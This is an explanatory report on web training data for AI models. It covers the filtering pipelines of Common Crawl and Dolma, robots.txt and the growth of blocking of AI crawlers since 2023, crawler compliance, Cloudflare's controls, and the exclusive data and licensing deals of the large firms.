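# Open training data and open models as a counterweight to data monopolies: the scraping dispute and its consequences

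## What is web training data, and why is access to it disputed?

Web training data is the text, code and images that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) copy from public websites to train models. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Most of that text comes from the web. Pablo Villalobos, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated in a December 2024 feature in Nature that training sets had grown a hundredfold since 2020, from hundreds of billions of tokens to tens of trillions. The company Reflection trained its model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

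Search engines have copied web pages for decades, but they send readers to those pages. A chatbot can answer from what its model learned, so the reader may never visit the source. Many publishers therefore object to training without permission or payment. The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, and eight more newspapers filed a similar suit in April 2024. The counterargument is that training is fair use, which under US law permits some copying of protected works without permission. Meanwhile, site owners have begun to block the programs that collect training text, which also affects people who want to train models but have not yet copied the web. If courts make developers pay, "academics will be most hit by these deals", Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Nature. One proposed remedy is to publish datasets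 and models that anyone can use.

### From web page to token

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages, stores what it finds and follows the links to further pages. Copying pages in bulk this way is known as scraping. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. Crawling at scale takes considerable money and expertise, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) point out in *The FineWeb Datasets*, and many developers start instead from Common Crawl's archive.

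Common Crawl is a small non-profit organisation with about 18 staff. Gil Elbaz, an entrepreneur who had earlier sold a company to Google, founded it in 2007, and his family's foundation still provides most of the money. Elbaz believed that crawl data should be open to anyone, and the aim was to give researchers and smaller businesses the kinds and amounts of data that usually only companies like Google have (Mozilla Foundation, 2024). Common Crawl says its crawler, CCBot, prioritises pages near the centre of the web's network of links. The organisation publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages. Amazon hosts the archive, now over 10 petabytes, for free download. Common Crawl cites a finding by Mozilla that at least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of this archive.

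Raw pages are poor training material, and most of them never reach a model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented every step in building Dolma 3, the dataset behind a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. They took 104 crawls, from mid-2013 to the end of 2024, and extracted the plain text from the HTML. A blocklist of addresses then removed spam and adult sites. Length limits removed about 40 percent of all documents, and limits on symbols and other non-alphabetic characters removed another 22 percent. Further rules cut pages with repeated text, shop boilerplate such as "items in cart", and text in languages other than English. This stage cost only about $11,300 in rented computing.

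The team then removed duplicates, because the same article may appear on dozens of sites and in every monthly crawl. They first deleted exact copies, then near-copies (documents whose sets of short word sequences overlap by about 80 percent), and finally passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across documents, such as page headers and footers.

| Stage of Dolma 3's web data | What remained |
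|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion documents |
| After filtering | 38.7 billion documents |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion documents |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion documents |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion documents |
| Split into tokens | about 8 trillion tokens |

Fewer than 4% of the documents remained. The team then sorted these into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, dropped weak material and repeated some of the best. The final training mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters from general web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs and code.

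These numbers depend heavily on the compilers' choices. For FineWeb, another dataset drawn from Common Crawl, Penedo and colleagues had 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. When they removed duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, only 4 trillion were left, and a model trained on a sample of them did barely better than one trained with the duplicates still in. In one crawl from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine tenths they had deleted, because it held more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models. Further filters brought FineWeb to 15 trillion, and a subset chosen for educational value to 1.3 trillion. The choice of language matters as much, since only about 40 percent of the extracted documents passed FineWeb's test for English, according to *FineWeb2*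 (2025), its multilingual successor. So there is no single figure for how much usable text the web holds. Skill in selecting text is part of what a developer owns, and many developers keep their methods secret.

### What a site owner can enforce

Since 1994, site owners have been able to give crawlers instructions through a shared convention, the Robots Exclusion Protocol. The owner places a plain text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site. Each group of lines in the file names a crawler and lists the paths it may or may not fetch. An owner can, for instance, bar CCBot but let Googlebot, Google's search crawler, visit everything. A crawler not named in the file follows the group marked with an asterisk, and if there is no such group, it may fetch any page. If two rules conflict, the one with the longer, more specific path applies, so an owner can allow access to a folder but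 block one image inside it.

All of this works only if the crawler cooperates. *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues), the current text of the standard, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advises owners who need real control to use a measure such as a password. Crawlers also supply their own names, so a dishonest operator can give a false one.

The protocol's rules also apply to crawlers, not purposes, so an owner who welcomes search but refuses AI training can say so only if the crawler's operator uses separate names for the two, as Google does. In the terms of service, the conditions a site publishes for its users, an owner can forbid in ordinary language any use of the content for commercial purposes, for a competing service or for AI. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study of 14,000 web domains, reports that most crawlers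 ignore such terms. The terms may still give the owner grounds for a lawsuit. The study also found that a site's terms and its robots.txt file frequently contradict each other, so a developer who wants to respect the owner's wishes cannot always tell what they are.

The legal weight of these signals varies by country. *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (Castro, 2026), published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours permissive rules, compares the two main regimes, those of the US and the EU. US courts have generally treated pages without a login as open to automated collection. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court held that scraping public profiles probably does not violate the main federal statute against unauthorised computer access. However, US copyright law forbids circumventing access controls such as paywalls. EU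 law permits copying for text and data mining, but developers must comply if rightsholders opt out in a machine-readable form. According to Castro, complying with this kind of opt-out is voluntary in the United States.

Opting out of web crawling does not remove pages that have already been collected. Common Crawl does not alter its archive files once it has written them, so a publisher who blocks CCBot today keeps new pages out of future crawls, but the old pages remain in the archive and in every downloaded copy. This has led to a dispute over deletion. Common Crawl calls the allegation that it lied to publishers "untrue" in PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*.

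### How developers stopped describing their data

Developers once disclosed a good deal about their data sources. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) listed the datasets used to train GPT-3, the OpenAI model that drew wide attention to the field, and gave each one's size and weight in the mix. Most of the tokens came from filtered Common Crawl data. But two of the named datasets, the large book collections Books1 and Books2, had still not been released when *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reviewed the available corpora.

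By 2023 OpenAI had stopped giving even the list. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mentions public data, such as internet data, and data licensed from other companies, but gives no details of how OpenAI built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Other firms did the same. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the first version of the Allen Institute's dataset, notes that Meta documented the training data of its first Llama model but described that of Llama 2 only vaguely, although anyone could download the model.

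*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their work. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour by an unknown amount, because the team rewrote the indicators and added new companies between the two editions. Still, outsiders can seldom inspect the data a leading firm has collected, so most evidence about private holdings is indirect.

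### What "open" means

Some developers publish their data in full, but the word "open" has several meanings. An openly released dataset is one that anyone can download, such as FineWeb or Dolma. Both carry the ODC-By licence, which lets people use the collection for any purpose if they credit its makers. The licence covers the collection as a database but cannot grant rights in the individual documents, which belong to their writers or publishers. The Dolma paper acknowledges that large web crawls may contain copyrighted material, and adds that no current tool can find it reliably in a corpus of Dolma's size. An earlier free dataset, *The Pile* (2021), included Books3, a set of books copied from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. The Dolma team left Books3 out because it was at the centre of court cases.

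In an openly licensed dataset, by contrast, every document is in the public domain or carries a licence that permits any use. Some parts of Dolma, such as the old books from Project Gutenberg, would meet this standard on their own, but the web pages would not. Someone who trains a model on an openly released dataset like Dolma therefore saves the labour of crawling and filtering web pages, but faces much the same copyright question as a firm that scraped them itself.

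Models also vary in how open they are. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Beam, publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and modify it. The weights do not show which texts the model was trained on, and many open-weight developers keep their data private. A fully open model, such as Olmo 3, comes with its weights, training data and training code. Ettinger and colleagues argue that only this kind of release lets researchers trace a model's reasoning back to the text it learned from. Olmo 3 was trained mainly on Common Crawl pages, so a model can be fully open without being trained on openly licensed data.

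### The argument in four claims

Critics often speak of a "data monopoly", by which they usually mean that a few firms have data that newcomers can no longer collect and cannot afford to buy. Such data may include old copies of pages that have since closed, text under private licences, and first-party data, which a firm gathers from the users of its own services. The term is loose, because a monopoly in economics is a market with one seller, while no single firm owns the text of the web and several large competing firms hold overlapping copies of it.

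Spelled out, the case for open data and open models as a counterweight consists of four claims:

1. The leading firms collected their web data before access closed.
2. Access has since closed to those who came later.
3. What the leading firms hold matters to the quality of a model, and others cannot easily replace it.
4. Open datasets and open weights restore access, at an acceptable risk.

Carrier and Slater have put the argument in a legal form, which turns on court rulings and licence fees.

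The claims need different kinds of evidence, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. The first is historical and hard to check now that firms no longer describe their collections. The second can be measured, and Longpre and colleagues found a steep rise in blocking from mid-2023, but a robots.txt block stops only the crawlers that obey it. The third depends on how much worse a model becomes without the closed pages after its developer has filled the gap with other text, which a count of those pages doesn't show.

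The fourth claim combines two remedies, open datasets and open model weights. An open dataset lets a newcomer train a model from scratch, provided the newcomer can pay for the computing. Published weights provide a model already trained on someone else's data, including data the newcomer could never have obtained. Releasing a dataset can also spread personal information and copyrighted text, while releasing weights makes a model's abilities available to anyone who wants to misuse them.

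## How much of the web has been closed to AI crawlers since 2023?

Robots.txt rules now disallow AI crawlers on a small share of the web but a large share of news sites. The usual baseline is a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, who measured how much training text had come from sites that now restrict crawlers. Most later surveys count sites instead, so their figures can't be combined with the audit's to show a trend.

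### The 2024 audit

The team started with C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three free training datasets drawn from Common Crawl's archive. From each they took the 2,000 web domains that had supplied the most tokens, which came to about 3,950 domains after removing overlaps. They added a random 10,000 of the roughly ten million domains that occur in all three. For every domain they looked up copies of the robots.txt file and the terms of service at monthly intervals from January 2016 to April 2024, using the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of past web pages.

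A domain counted as fully restricted if its robots.txt file barred at least one of seven organisations from the whole site. Five of these were AI developers (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta) and two were non-profit archives (Common Crawl and the Internet Archive).

Fully restricted domains accounted for about 1 percent of the tokens in each dataset in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 percent by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, and among news sites in that group it rose from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent. The steep rise came directly after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended, the names a site can block to refuse their AI training. Most of the sites that closed had already blocked crawlers from some folders.

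On paper, terms of service restricted far more text. About 45 to 55 percent of the tokens came from domains whose terms forbid crawling or AI use in some form. This estimate is rough because it relies on the random sample for smaller sites. The margin of error for RefinedWeb is plus or minus 30 percentage points.

The robots.txt figures are firmer, but they err in both directions as a measure of what a developer has lost. They leave out sites that closed only some of their pages. On the other hand, a site that barred only OpenAI counts in full, although every other developer could still collect it. The rates for each organisation differ a great deal, as the team found for the largest sources of C4 in April 2024:

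| Crawler | Share of tokens on sites that fully bar it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google's AI crawler | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
| Google Search | 1.0% |

These rates complicate the claim that the leading firms kept their access while newcomers lost it. Site owners barred the best-known AI company six times as often as Meta, and few sites would have had a rule naming an unknown company's crawler. Longpre and colleagues think many owners did not know about the smaller developers or could not keep their lists up to date. Some owners also got the names wrong. About 4.5 percent of sites barred "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", which Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not ClaudeBot, the crawler Anthropic runs.

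However, many newcomers rely on Common Crawl, which lost as much access as Anthropic did. Almost no sites block Googlebot, because Google Search sends them visitors. Site owners can use Google-Extended to keep their pages out of the training of Google's Gemini models without leaving search. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) notes that this has no effect on AI Overviews and AI Mode, the generated answers inside Google Search. To stay out of those, a publisher would have to block Googlebot too and disappear from the search results. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* quotes a description of this as an "unenviable choice". Competition authorities have started to look at this arrangement.

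### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The broadest later survey, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), covers the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites, collected in September 2025. About a tenth of the sites barred GPTBot from the whole site. Slightly fewer barred CCBot (9.5 percent) and ClaudeBot (9.1 percent), while 4.0 percent barred Googlebot, a share that had barely changed since 2023. Popular sites were more likely to block GPTBot, and a quarter of the top thousand did. Blocking also varied by subject, with rates above 14 percent for news and entertainment sites and only 4 percent for shopping sites.

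AnswerIndex's more recent *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular domains on 25 November 2026. Of the 6,368 robots.txt files that AnswerIndex could read, 16.8 percent barred GPTBot and 17.8 percent barred CCBot. AnswerIndex first published a figure of 25.2 percent for GPTBot because it had counted 715 sites that refused access to their robots.txt file as closed to every crawler. The standard lets a crawler treat such a refusal as if the site had no rules, so the corrected figure is the right measure of stated rules. But a site that blocks an unfamiliar program from its robots.txt file may well block it from its articles too, so actual access could be worse than 16.8 percent suggests. The two surveys rank sites by different methods, so they do not show whether blocking rose between 2025 and 2026.

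Some surveys report higher numbers because they count any site that refuses at least one training crawler. Atalaya AI's *We checked 751 popular sites in Mexico, the US and Canada* (2026) gives 29.3 percent for its US sample, 20.2 percent for Mexico and 13.2 percent for Canada. Only 9.0, 2.9 and 2.5 percent, respectively, refused all eight training crawlers on its list, so most sites that refuse one still allow at least one other. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (September 2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of top sites are closed to AI crawlers. Atalaya AI offers crawler checks to site owners and Zyte sells scraping tools, so both have a business interest in the subject.

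News publishers are far stricter. The marketing company BuzzStream studied 100 leading news sites in the United States and Britain and found that 79 percent blocked at least one training crawler, according to Search Engine Journal. Press Gazette reports that 58 percent of the American sites in the study blocked Google-Extended, twice the British share.

At the other end, young software companies rarely block AI training crawlers. For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and read their robots.txt files on 7 October 2026. Of 569 sites with a usable result, 18 barred a training crawler and 467 did not mention any AI crawler. These companies want their sites to be found, and most of the text on them is marketing and documentation. The team runs a company that sells measurements of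 how visible a business is in AI answers, so it gains when businesses take an interest in AI crawlers. However, it fixed its counting rules before collecting the sample and released the results for each site without the names. It warns that the results do not generalise to publishers or the wider web.

| Sites | What counts as blocking | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million most visited, September 2025 | Bars GPTBot | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
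| Thousand most visited, September 2025 | Bars GPTBot | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 10,000 most popular, November 2026 | Bars GPTBot | 16.8% | AnswerIndex |
| 266 popular sites, mostly US, October 2026 | Bars any of 8 training crawlers | 29.3% | Atalaya AI |
| 100 leading US and UK news sites | Bars any training crawler | 79% | Search Engine Journal |
| 569 start-up sites, October 2026 | Bars any of 7 training crawlers | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |

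The start-up figure is close to what Longpre and colleagues found for ordinary domains in 2024. In their random sample, 3.4 percent of domains had a restrictive robots.txt file, compared with 26.5 percent of the 2,000 largest sources. The typical website is still open to AI crawlers but supplies little text, so counting sites understates how much text has been closed to them.

### Reputable and unreliable news sites

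Blocking also varies among news sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using classifications from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates outlets for accuracy and political slant. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, while misinformation sites named fewer than one.

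The gap has widened. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23 percent of the reputable sites had such a rule. By May 2025 nearly 60 percent did, while the share of misinformation sites with one stayed below 10 percent.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern with a somewhat different list of outlets. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4 percent refused GPTBot, compared with 3.7 percent of those rated low. Politically neutral outlets refused it most often, at 58.0 percent, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. Both studies rely on ratings from the same organisation, so any error in those ratings would affect both. Still, the differences are so large that a few misjudged outlets would hardly change them. Established publishers probably refuse more often because they have articles they can license, while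 sites that spread false stories mainly want readers.

There are signs of this in the training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46 percent in text collected in 2020 to 0.26 percent in text collected in 2025. The share was already tiny, and other changes in what Common Crawl collects may have contributed to the drop. But the share of FineWeb text that a classifier graded as educational rose slightly, from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent after.

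### Why site owners block

Publishers mostly want to be paid. In May 2026, Dow Jones, which owns The Wall Street Journal, changed its robots.txt files to disallow every crawler not on an approved list (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). The Journal's list has more than 60 entries, including three that belong to OpenAI, whose licensing deal with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp, is worth over $250 million. Nolly Evans, the chief development officer at Dow Jones, told Deck that the new rule "signals to third parties that they must negotiate and partner directly with us".

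A list of approved crawlers is much worse for newcomers than a list of banned ones, because it shuts out every developer that hasn't signed a contract. In 2024 an obscure developer could still get access if nobody had thought to name its crawler. Approved lists are rare so far. The analytics firm Known Agents found that about 2 percent of 1,000 leading English-language publishers refuse all crawlers by default, though these include Reuters and several of News Corp's British and Australian papers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that some papers, including Le Monde and The Washington Post, let in OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others by name.

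A second complaint concerns lost visits. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 people in the United States. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent without one, and they clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1 percent. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a protocol under which AI agents would pay for access, relies on these figures but notes that Pew did not see people's screens and had to run the searches again to find out which ones produced a summary. The searches that trigger summaries may also be the ones that people can settle without opening a page. The figures concern AI search, so refusing only training crawlers does not affect them.

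Bots also add to the load on servers, and sites pay for the computing even if no human visits. Known Agents estimates that bots made around 34 percent of page views over 90 days on more than 5,000 randomly chosen websites. About 29 percent of those bots were related to AI, and the others included search crawlers and archivers. Known Agents sells tools for controlling bots, so it benefits from concern about them, but publishers describe the same trend. Evans spoke of "astronomical growth in bot traffic" while visits from people declined.

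### Whether crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University tested how far crawlers obey robots.txt in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025). They changed the file's rules in controlled experiments and tracked 130 bots that identified themselves, along with many anonymous ones, for 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all.

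The large firms' training crawlers have a better record. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, citing this experiment and another from 2025, write that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected the rules. Most of the doubt concerns programs that fetch pages to answer a question. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, has accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around robots.txt. OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when a user asks for it, will follow robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations without filtering them, the training data may include articles fetched this way, even from a site that refused GPTBot.

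*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to a group of publishers' sites in 30 days, and that only 0.15 percent of these were for robots.txt. A crawler can read the file once and then fetch hundreds of pages under the same rules, so this low share is compatible with full compliance.

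A developer can also get the text without running its own crawler. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with publishers, told reporters that the four firms have never promised to avoid Common Crawl or data bought from other scrapers.

The law is unsettled on whether a website owner could sue a crawler operator for ignoring a robots.txt file. Chang and He (2025) argue in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* that an operator who reads the file and then takes the pages has accepted a contract, and that courts could also treat this as negligence. They concede that only litigation can make this certain.

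### Blocking at the network level

Some sites now refuse to serve pages to AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the names of AI crawlers and found that 16.9 percent of reputable news sites turned away both ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, as did 9.8 percent of misinformation sites. These sites identified crawlers only by the name they gave, so a crawler using a false name would have got in. Larger publishers block more extensively. According to Deck, the magazine group People Inc. has blocked more than 30,000 bots since the start of 2026, up from about 2,000 before.

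Most owners leave this work to a service such as Cloudflare, which stands between a website and its visitors and can recognise crawlers by more than their names. Nearly 20 percent of the internet uses it, by the estimate in *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, so its default settings matter more than any single publisher's decision. It has tightened them in steps:

- In July 2024 it gave customers a button that blocks all AI crawlers, as recounted in The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*.
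- In July 2025 it moved to blocking by default and introduced pay-per-crawl, under which a site sets a price and turns away crawlers whose operators do not pay. Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare To Block AI Crawlers By Default & Pay Per Crawl Model* (2025) covered the launch.
- In July 2026 it announced separate switches for crawlers that serve search, training and agents (programs that act for a user), with new defaults from 15 September.

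Under Cloudflare's 2026 plan, new sites would block training crawlers and agents from any page with advertising but still allow search crawlers. Free accounts would move to the same settings unless their owners opted out, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*.

The most far-reaching part concerns crawlers that collect pages for both search and training. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* announced that customers who block training would also block Google's Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's BingBot unless they chose otherwise before the deadline. In a breakdown that Cloudflare published, crawlers with more than one purpose made up 36.6 percent of crawling, compared with 51.8 percent for training alone and 8.6 percent for search alone. The plan would remove the advantage that Googlebot had in the 2024 audit, but it would also harm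 site owners, because a page that Googlebot cannot fetch will eventually drop out of Google's results or lose its description there. Google could avoid the block by using separate crawlers for search and training.

Surveys of robots.txt files don't detect blocking at the network level. A site can have a permissive file and still block every AI crawler this way.

### Attempts at a common signal

Under the current system, a site owner has to know every crawler by name, and Known Agents lists more than 2,000 connected with AI. Several proposals would let owners state what their pages may be used for instead. One is Cloudflare's Content Signals, a line in robots.txt where the owner can put yes or no for search, input to AI answers, and AI training. If the owner leaves out a use, Cloudflare treats that as no stated preference. Cloudflare said it would add the line for customers who let it manage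 their robots.txt. Mehri and colleagues found such a line on 26 of the 569 start-up sites they studied.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which issued the robots.txt standard, has had a working group on AI preferences for nearly two years. Its draft *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) separates permission to fetch a page from permission to use it, so a site owner could let a crawler fetch a page but refuse its use for training. The group has mostly agreed on what "AI training" and "search" mean. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group is still arguing over the use of pages by trained models to answer questions.

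The large firms did not wait for a formal standard. On 30 October 2026, Kelley of Anthropic proposed a simpler method in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Site owners add rules to robots.txt for an invented crawler name that stands for AI training in general, and participating companies apply those rules to their own training. Existing crawlers can read the rules without new software. Anthropic began supporting the signal immediately, and OpenAI promised support "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. Google and Microsoft have also committed to it, but Meta has not. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and this one has no formal standing there, but Cooper expects that adoption by the four largest search and AI providers could make it the standard in practice.

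Critics object that the signal has no setting for search, so an owner still cannot allow search and refuse training in one place, even though Google and Microsoft run almost all of the web search market. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, complains that it treats training as permitted until the owner objects. Bannister called it "window dressing", though he granted that it gives publishers one more tool. If many owners adopt it, the differences between developers that the 2024 audit found should shrink. The same rule would apply to every company that honours the signal, including ones the owner has never heard of, but companies that do not honour it would keep their access.

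### Researchers, archives and Common Crawl

Robots.txt cannot distinguish a university from a company, so rules aimed at AI firms also block other users. Longpre and colleagues found that many site owners, tired of listing crawlers individually, had barred all of them with an asterisk. Others had barred web archives to keep AI developers from downloading their pages there. Common Crawl's data appears in more than 10,000 research articles, many of them on subjects far from AI. When a publisher blocks Common Crawl to keep its pages from OpenAI, researchers who depend on the archive lose those pages too.

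Websites now refuse CCBot about as often as they refuse the best-known AI crawlers. AnswerIndex's survey found slightly more refusals for CCBot than for GPTBot. In 2024 sites refused the Internet Archive less often than these crawlers, but its access has worsened since. Deck cites a May 2026 count of more than 340 local news outlets that limit the Archive's access to their journalism. Such limits also make the closing of the web harder to study, because Longpre's team and Steinacker-Olsztyn's both reconstructed past robots.txt files from the Archive's copies.

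Publishers single out Common Crawl because refusing OpenAI access achieves little if OpenAI can download the same article from a free archive. Some have therefore asked Common Crawl to remove articles that its crawler, CCBot, collected before they blocked it. Common Crawl denies that it misled anyone about those requests. Deleting the articles would give publishers back some control over their work, but it would hurt newcomers more than the leading firms, which have had years to download the archive.

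Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages from FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, and checked whether CCBot could still fetch them in August 2025. More than 20 percent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that now block CCBot from those pages. Anyone can still download the old text, but newer crawls are missing what those sites have published since.

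## What training data do the largest firms hold that a newcomer cannot get?

The hardest data for a newcomer to get is the posts and videos that people upload to the leading firms' own services and the conversations they have with those firms' chatbots. Much of the old web is still free to download. Publishers sell access to their archives, although the largest known deals cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Google's scanned books are harder to get than these but easier than the data from the firms' own services, because a rival could scan the same books at great expense. Most of the evidence comes from contracts, terms of service and outside studies.

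### Web pages collected before sites opted out

A robots.txt rule affects only a crawler's future visits. The developer keeps the copies it has already made and can reuse them for each new model. To get them deleted, the site owner would have to persuade the developer or win in court, and even then a model already trained on the pages would stay as it was.

A firm that crawled widely before mid-2023 holds text that many sites now refuse to let newcomers collect. But Common Crawl was copying the web in the same years, and anyone can still build on its old crawls for the cost of storage and computing, as the Allen Institute did with Dolma 3. So the firm's old crawls give it exclusive access only to material that Common Crawl missed.

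Nobody outside the largest firms knows how many web pages they hold that a newcomer cannot get, because none of them publishes a list of the pages it has stored. Common Crawl favours well-linked pages, while a company that runs a search engine has reason to go deeper into each site and return more often.

Stored text also becomes outdated. In the online magazine ProMarket, the economist Christian Peukert describes a field experiment in which personalised news recommendations lost their whole effect on clicks after a day and a half without fresh data about the reader. A ten-year-old explanation of long division is still a good one, and Peukert grants that few subjects change as fast as daily news. But an archive is little help with recent events, so a developer needs to keep crawling to cover them.

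### Scanned books

Google has scanned 40 million books at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (Carrier and Slater, 2025). That comes to between $5 and $25 a book. If the average book holds 100,000 tokens, which is a rough guess, the collection contains about 4 trillion tokens, two thirds as many as the whole training mix of Olmo 3. Google does not say how much of the collection it has used to train its models.

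A newcomer could buy second-hand copies and scan them. It could also approach the research libraries that received scans from Google, but Carrier and Slater doubt that they would all cooperate. Licensing is harder still because most books in copyright are out of print and their rightsholders do not actively manage them. Old publishing contracts also often leave it unclear whether the author or the publisher may license a book for training. Some developers instead downloaded books from pirate libraries, a practice now being disputed in court.

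Carrier and Slater conclude that only the largest technology companies could afford to repeat Google's effort. That is probably right for all 40 million books, but a developer could manage with fewer. At Google's cost per book, a million would cost $5 million to $25 million, plus the price of buying them. A well-funded start-up could pay that, but most university groups could not.

### Posts and videos on the firms' own platforms

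YouTube, Facebook and Instagram each have more than a billion users. Under their standard terms, Google and Meta have what Carrier and Slater call "effectively unfettered legal access" to what those users post, including for AI training. The material costs them little beyond running the services, which advertising already pays for.

People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, often with descriptions and transcripts, according to *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026), a working paper by a director at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Meta has trained models on public posts, and one database it used covers over 100 languages and holds billions of images and posts from Facebook. Microsoft has drawn on LinkedIn, its search engine Bing and the code-sharing site GitHub, and the social network X shared its users' posts with its sister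 company xAI. Most of these companies changed their terms without explicitly telling users. They usually train on users' data by default, and Meta gave Europeans a way to opt out only after complaints and lawsuits.

Newcomers cannot get the largest firms' data on the same terms. Google has told other companies that training on YouTube videos violates the site's terms of service, and X has restricted both scraping and access to its official data feed.

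*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2025), a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, objects that anyone can scrape public posts. This is true only of posts visible without logging in, and even then a platform can block the scraper or sue it for breach of contract. Scraping also misses data the public never sees, such as search queries, clicks and records of which videos people watched to the end.

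Platforms can also close pages that used to be open. The discussion site Reddit sells its data. Vargas (2026) reports in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that the site will test a version for logged-in users only, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it. Logged-out visitors will still see the homepage, according to Fischer (2026) in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*.

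### Licensed archives

Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine publisher's content licensing business, has logged 99 deals between AI companies and content owners, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Besides newspapers, the sellers include Shutterstock, Freepik, Tumblr and WordPress, which all sold images or text early on, as The Information reported.

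News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, signed first with OpenAI and then, in 2026, with Meta. The Meta contract covers British and American content (TheWrap, *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*) and lets Meta train on the archives and use current articles in its AI products (The Decoder, *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*). Few deals have a public price, but Reddit's contracts from early 2024 were worth $203 million in total (Snow, *The AI data gold rush is over*). One of the buyers was Google, whose contract was close to its end in July 2026, when Quartz (2026) covered the renewal talks.

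| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | Over $250 million for five years | TheWrap |
| News Corp and Meta (2026) | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | The Decoder |
| Reddit and Google (2024) | $60 million a year | Quartz |
| Reddit and OpenAI (2024) | $60 million | Radsch |
| The New York Times and Google | $100 million | The Media Copilot |

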